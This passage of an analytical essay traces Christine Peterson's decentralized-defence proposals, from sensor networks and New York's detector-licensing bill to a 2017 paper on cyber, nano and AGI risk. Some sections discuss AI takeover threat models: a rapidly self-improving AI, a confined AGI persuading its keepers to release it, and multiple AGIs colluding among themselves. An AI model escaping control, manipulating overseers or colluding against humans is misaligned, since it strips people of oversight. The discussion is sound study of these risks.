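Much of this disagreement is about speed. In his first talk Yudkowsky described how an AI that could improve its own intelligence might keep doing so, with each improvement making the next one easier. He pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. If two towns took an hour to share a sensor reading, such a mind would do more than a century's thinking in that time. Neither Peterson's agreements between communities nor Hughes's treaties would help much against such an AI, and the character of the first one would matter most. If progress took decades,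 other institutions would have time to respond, and relying on a single project would look reckless. Hughes conceded that such rapid progress was possible, but said that people should then be discussing how to prevent it.

Like Yudkowsky's plan, Peterson's 2003 plan for a fast, open nanotechnology project depended on responsible people developing the technology first. Her 2007 proposal was more modest. She assumed that dangerous people would sometimes get hold of powerful weapons anyway, and proposed trying to find the weapons in time.

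Bill McKibben, an environmental writer and the author of *Enough* (2003), told the 2006 summit by video link from Maine that people should not want to reach the singularity at all. He said that we should aim to live rather than to live forever. According to the live notes in Fight Aging!'s roundup, he also said that people were less happy than fifty years earlier, and accused enthusiasts of always answering that more is better. The note-taker replied that most futurists care just as much about living now, and that McKibben was confusing correlation with cause. The second reply is fair, because a fall in happiness alongside new technology doesn't show that the technology caused it. But if people really had become much richer without becoming happier, the enthusiasts would still need to explain why further growth would be different.

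Peterson had told Congress that bans were infeasible. This answers a proposal for prohibition but not McKibben's claim that people already have enough, because someone could agree that a ban would fail and still regret what was coming. Peterson and McKibben also shared some ground, as she counted the biosphere's survival as part of success in her 2006 abstract.

### Whether Hibbard's complaint applies to Peterson

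Hibbard complained that the statements speakers had published on the first summit's website included no case for regulation. He treated McKibben separately, as someone who wanted to ban the new technologies completely. Hibbard wanted someone to argue for the middle position, in which governments would allow intelligent machines but regulate them.

The complaint is accurate, at least about Peterson's published statement. In her abstract, she mentions conditions for success but not laws, and the question assigned to her in the press release that Yudkowsky circulated does not specify the means.

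In her defence, Peterson had supported safety rules and verified arms control for nanotechnology in testimony in 2003. Hibbard would probably not have accepted this as an answer, because he did not count the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology as support for regulating intelligent machines. Hibbard wrote before the talks took place, so Peterson may still have called for regulating intelligent machines at the summit.

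Hibbard most wanted to hear Hughes, whose absence puzzled him. The organizers invited Hughes the following year, but it is unknown whether Hibbard's complaint influenced the invitation.

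## What became of the proposal after 2007

Peterson's network could work only if the law let ordinary people own the sensors. Four months after the second summit, New York City considered making it a crime to own one without police permission.

### New York's bill to license detectors

The bill, known as Intro 650, came before the City Council's Public Safety Committee on 8 January 2008 at the request of Mayor Michael Bloomberg. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, published the text of an early revision. Anyone possessing or using a biological, chemical or radiological detector would need a free permit from the police commissioner, renewable every five years. Applicants would have to describe the device and supply an emergency plan, and the commissioner could also judge their "character and fitness". Owners would have to report any alarm to the police immediately. Possessing a detector without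 a permit would be a misdemeanor.

Richard Falkenrath, the police department's deputy commissioner for counterterrorism, told the committee that the city wanted to prevent false alarms by knowing where the detectors were and making sure they were reliable. He said officials at the federal Department of Homeland Security had suggested the law. The Village Voice's *NYPD Seeks an Air Monitor Crackdown for New Yorkers* (2008) pointed out that the costly false alarms he feared had not happened. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin found the city's rationale "unconvincing" in *A License for Geiger Counters?* (2008).

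The worry was more reasonable for the kind of network Peterson had in mind, because thousands of sensors would produce regular false alarms even if each one was very reliable. Minimum technical standards might have reduced their number, but the duty to report would have sent the rest straight to the police. The police would then have run the response to alarms from a system that citizens were supposed to control.

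Unions, environmental groups and scientists opposed the bill. *NYPD Shills Terror Bill* (Bennett, 2008) gives their unofficial slogan as "When air monitors have been outlawed, only outlaws will have air monitors!" Peter Vallone, the councilman who had introduced the bill, supplied some of their best evidence. He recalled that the Environmental Protection Agency had declared the air around Ground Zero safe after the attacks of September 2001, and that independent testers had proved the agency wrong. When he asked whether such testers would now need a permit first, Falkenrath promised only to look at the question carefully.

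Independent readings can also calm people. Three Columbia University scientists made this point in a *New York Times* article, which NYC Rubber Room Reporter's *STOP INTRO 650 Which Would Require a Permit to Monitor Air Quality* (2008) reposted. After a steam pipe exploded in Midtown in 2007, scientists had quickly allayed fears of asbestos in the air.

Vallone withdrew the bill from a planned quick vote, and the city began adding exemptions. One critic had noted that a safety specialist changing planes in New York with a detector would be committing a crime, and an early revision exempted people who were only transporting one. The fifth version exempted detectors not kept to give early warning of a biological, chemical or radiological attack. In *Testimony Before the Joint Legislative Budget Hearing on Health*, Haroules objected on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union that a police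 officer could hardly tell why someone owned a detector by looking at it.

These exemptions did not help Peterson, because they protected people who tested for asbestos or sewage but still required permits for sensors meant to detect weapons, the kind she wanted citizens to run. Several opponents might have accepted that result. The Columbia scientists suggested limiting the bill to real-time detectors of terrorist weapons, although they also raised the possibility of no permits at all. Haroules proposed a task force that might set up a register of fixed weapon detectors. The president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association said in EHS Today's *AIHA, NYCOSH Protest Air Monitoring Bill* that qualified people should make the final interpretation of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a network of volunteers.

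Opponents were still campaigning against the bill on 28 December 2008. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency planners, called the bill's status unclear, and there is no known record of the council passing it. Peterson still described it as a proposal at the Open Science Summit in 2010. She responded to it by saying that people have "a freedom to sense" and must assert it.

This was uncertain as a statement of American law. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the Supreme Court had said very little about restrictions on gathering information, as opposed to spreading it. The blog said there was a credible First Amendment argument against the city's plan to license detectors, because the city feared that people would misread them and frighten others, and courts dislike that kind of reason. But it also said nobody could predict how a court would rule. The political case for such a freedom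 is stronger, since at Ground Zero the official reassurance was wrong and outsiders with instruments corrected it.

### The Open Source Sensing initiative

In June 2009 the Foresight Institute launched Open Source Sensing to influence how people would use cheap sensors before they became pervasive. The initiative covered environmental sensing as well as weapons, and invited individuals and organizations to help develop new applications. OStatic's *Open Source Sensing Initiative Eyes How Sensors Affect Privacy and More* (2009) welcomed it and directed readers to a blog and to material from the 2008 convention, but described no sensor or software that the initiative had built.

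Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the launch, arguing that citizens have to watch governments as well as be watched by them. On Slashdot, much of the discussion under destinyland's post drifted into campaign finance and whether politicians deserve privacy. One reader replied to Templeton that the important things governments do happen in private, such as a conversation between police and prosecutors about the real reasons for an arrest. Open sensors in public places would not reveal these. This is a good objection to Templeton's aim, but not to Peterson's narrower aim of finding weapons.

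Another reader predicted a wave of lawsuits as soon as people discovered radioactivity in their neighborhoods. Someone replied that they would want a legal remedy if a neighbor's house really was dangerous. This partly answers the question of who responds to an alarm, at least for a slow hazard such as a leaking radioactive source, but a court would be far too slow for anthrax.

Peterson was still giving out the initiative's web address in 2010, but how long it lasted after that is unknown. By then she had also changed her emphasis. She spoke of "open source biodefense" and worried about accidents as well as deliberate abuse in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. She thought there might be about fifteen years to prepare, until roughly 2025. She skipped the negotiations about who would get the data as too exotic for the occasion, although the network could not have worked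 without them.

### Why secure computing comes first

In their 2017 paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann applied decentralized defence to a much wider set of dangers. Miller was a computer security specialist at Google, and Duettmann worked with Peterson at Foresight. The three used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean machines that exceed human intelligence in all intellectual tasks.

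The paper treats today's dangers as small parts of later ones. Advanced nanotechnology could do everything a biological weapon can and more, so a world safe from nanotechnology would already be safe from biological weapons. Similarly, a world safe from AGI would have to be safe from ordinary cyberattacks. Even if the first AGI stayed confined, the knowledge of how to build one would spread, and somebody would release one. Other computer systems would then have to make it follow agreed rules, which it could break if it found flaws in those systems.

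Peterson and colleagues argued that most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has been given access to. On an ordinary computer, a malicious game may be able to read the owner's letters because it runs with the owner's permissions. Under capability-based security, it could read them only if someone had given it access. Their best example of secure software was seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of security and had survived a full-scale test attack.

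The obstacle is adoption, because trillions of dollars' worth of software already runs on insecure foundations. A small company has little reason to rebuild them while attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. The paper estimates the tolerance for extra cost at about 3 percent. It proposes growing secure systems inside the existing ones until they can take over, as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

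After insecure operating systems, the paper ranks the hardware supply chain as the hardest problem, because a manufacturer could hide a trap door in a chip. Peterson and colleagues suggested using an open processor design and arranging its circuits at random on each reprogrammable chip, so that a saboteur would not know where to tamper. They estimated that this would cost at least a factor of ten in performance. Ethereum, a network whose many participants all check the same computations, avoids the need to trust any single chip, but they thought it at least ten thousand times more costly again. Together that makes

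10 × 10,000 = 100,000

times the cost of ordinary computing. Such a network could record a treaty's rules and votes, but it could hardly analyze a constant flow of data from thousands of laboratories.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that a formally secure system would remain secure against an attacker of any intelligence. A proof does hold however intelligent the attacker is, but a clever attacker would target its assumptions. The proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware behaves as described. It also does not cover the people in charge, whom Bostrom thought a superintelligence might persuade to release it. Peterson and colleagues found that degree of gullibility implausible. This seems the weakest part of their case, because ordinary fraud already works by persuasion.

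### Automated arms control

Peterson and her co-authors needed secure computers partly because they had changed their minds about how much a monitoring system should observe. In the earlier proposal, sensors would be able to detect only weapons. By 2017 they thought that preventing a biological attack would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, since the attack might come from a few people in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment.

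They compared three ways to do this. Governments could watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens could watch governments in return, as the writer David Brin had proposed, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. They preferred the third, a decentralized network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to people unless the data meet criteria everyone has agreed on in advance.

To give an example that is not theirs, a treaty might put a monitor in every machine that can assemble dangerous molecules. The monitor would compare each job with an agreed description of weapon components and keep the record encrypted unless there was a match. A match would send every treaty member the same alert at once, so no government could quietly suppress it. An innocent laboratory's protection would depend entirely on the software and the criteria, because the monitor would inspect all of its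 work. A flaw in the software would expose far more than a flaw in an anthrax sensor.

The paper's one precedent is ThinThread, a surveillance program started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA). It encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The NSA cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later used a similar system without the protections. An agency that runs a system alone can remove its safeguards, which supports the paper's case for spreading control but also shows that encryption guarantees little on its own.

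Detection would not be enough for nanotechnology, so the paper adopted Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a network of defensive machines that would monitor one another and immediately disable any that malfunctioned. Its designers would work in the open, and all parties would switch it on simultaneously. Control of the shield would be decentralized, but it would hold what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force". Its power would be universal and nobody could opt out, whereas Peterson's 2008 list had included voluntary participation.

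The plan depends on people designing the shield after they know how to build advanced nanotechnology but before they can build it. The authors doubted that anyone would use that time well. A country that finished first might attack before its rivals caught up, and even peaceful countries might strike out of fear that others would. They wrote that they saw no simple answer.

### Many machines instead of one

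Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried that one AGI would suddenly pull ahead and take over the world, and concluded that its builders must give it the right goals. Peterson and colleagues replied that if people had enough control over the first AGI to choose its goals, they should use that control to prevent any takeover. They argued that developers should deploy many AGIs at the same time, serving different owners and checking each other.

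They argued that civilization is already a superintelligence made up of people, companies and states with conflicting aims, and that it serves human interests fairly well because most of its dealings are voluntary. Their model was the US Constitution, whose framers concentrated on preventing tyranny by setting institutions against each other rather than on defining the ideal government. This approach avoids having to settle what humans ultimately want before the technology arrives.

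The argument is attractive, but being able to choose a machine's goals is different from being able to make competitors share their lead. A developer who could choose the goals might still refuse to share its lead. The argument also works best if AGI arrives gradually, and the authors agreed with Bostrom that a sudden arrival was more likely. Institutions also check each other partly because they are made up of people who need one another, while several AGIs might find it easier to bargain among themselves than with humans.

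The paper partly recognizes this last problem. Once machines do all work better than people, people will have only property to trade. The paper therefore revives Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. A trust would release most of it gradually. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to define an equal share. The shares would also have value only if the AGIs respected human property, which is much of what the plan is supposed to secure.

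### Peterson on AI in August 2017

Peterson gave her own views in the interview with Wiblin, recorded on 13 August 2017 according to Foresight Institute. She had just helped run a workshop on AGI, where some participants thought there was a real chance it would arrive in under ten years. Most expected it later, but she called the possibility "a little alarming". She wanted plans that would be useful whether AGI came early or late, and did not think a colony on Mars would be safe from a dangerous AI on Earth.

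Her most immediate worry was about simpler software. She expected that within two or three years AI would be able to search automatically for security flaws, and that attackers could use it to cut off food, water and electricity. She compared patching existing systems to mending a rusty pail, which soon leaks somewhere else. She relayed a proposal, whose author she did not name, for the NSA to wait ten years and then publish every flaw it knew of, giving everyone time to move to secure systems. The deadline might overcome the adoption problem, but anyone who missed it would be defenceless.

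Peterson also said that offence is generally easier than defence, and that she did not know whether technology should advance faster or slower. She has discussed AI and the threats she finds most credible in an undated podcast, *Foresight Institute's Christine Peterson*.

### Tracking problems through sewage

Public wastewater monitoring is a good test of whether sensing can track problems without tracking people, though it did not grow out of Peterson's proposal. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national system with state and local health departments since 2020. Laboratories test sewage for genetic material from viruses, including the coronavirus, influenza A and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The agency publishes the trends online, and anyone can download the data. A sample from a sewage plant that serves 100,000 people can show that an infection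 is spreading without showing who has it.

So Peterson's motto is workable. But governments run most of this monitoring, which suggests that centralized sensing can also respect privacy if its operators sample large groups and publish the results.

Her hope that sensors would ignore drugs has fared worse. In March 2025 the European Union Drugs Agency published the results of testing sewage from 128 cities in 26 countries for cocaine, cannabis, amphetamine and other drugs. The results are reported by city and don't identify users. Still, a sewage sample is the opposite of a verifiably limited sensor, because a laboratory can test it for one thing today and something else next year.

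Smaller groups also have less privacy. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in one dormitory's sewage, tested all 311 people there and found two who were infected. The sewage test tracked the problem, but the university had to find the infected people to act on it. That was clearly worthwhile in a pandemic. The same two steps would work for drugs, so the limits have to cover what officials may do after a positive result as well as what the laboratory may look for.

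### Open defences and open models

Cryptocurrency offers a test of Peterson's 2009 claim that only open source defences would keep up with rapidly advancing attacks, although she did not present it as one. In 2017 she told Wiblin that the Bitcoin code in effect carried a $40 billion reward for anyone who broke it, and that nobody had. The code of the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, was public and had passed an initial review, but hackers exploited a known bug in it and took about $60 million, according to Peterson and colleagues. Ethereum's community responded by creating a new version of the network in which the theft had never happened.

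Everyone had a chance to fix the DAO's bug because its code was public, but thieves exploited it first. The repair also depended on Ethereum's users agreeing to rewrite a shared record, and nobody could undo a release of anthrax that way. Bitcoin's survival is better evidence for Peterson's claim, because it shows that open code can withstand constant attack. But because she said "only," her claim also depends on secret code failing under the same pressure, which neither case tests.

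Openness is riskier with AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pointed out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, nobody can withdraw all the copies. A website's owner wants to replace faulty software, but someone using an old model to attack websites has no reason to switch to a safer one.

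This matters more for Cascio's and Hall's case for open AI than for Peterson's claim, which was about defensive technology. But publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A small software project can check its code without depending on a large company, and an attacker can search the same code with no company watching. A developer can let defenders use the model first, but their head start ends once the weights are public.
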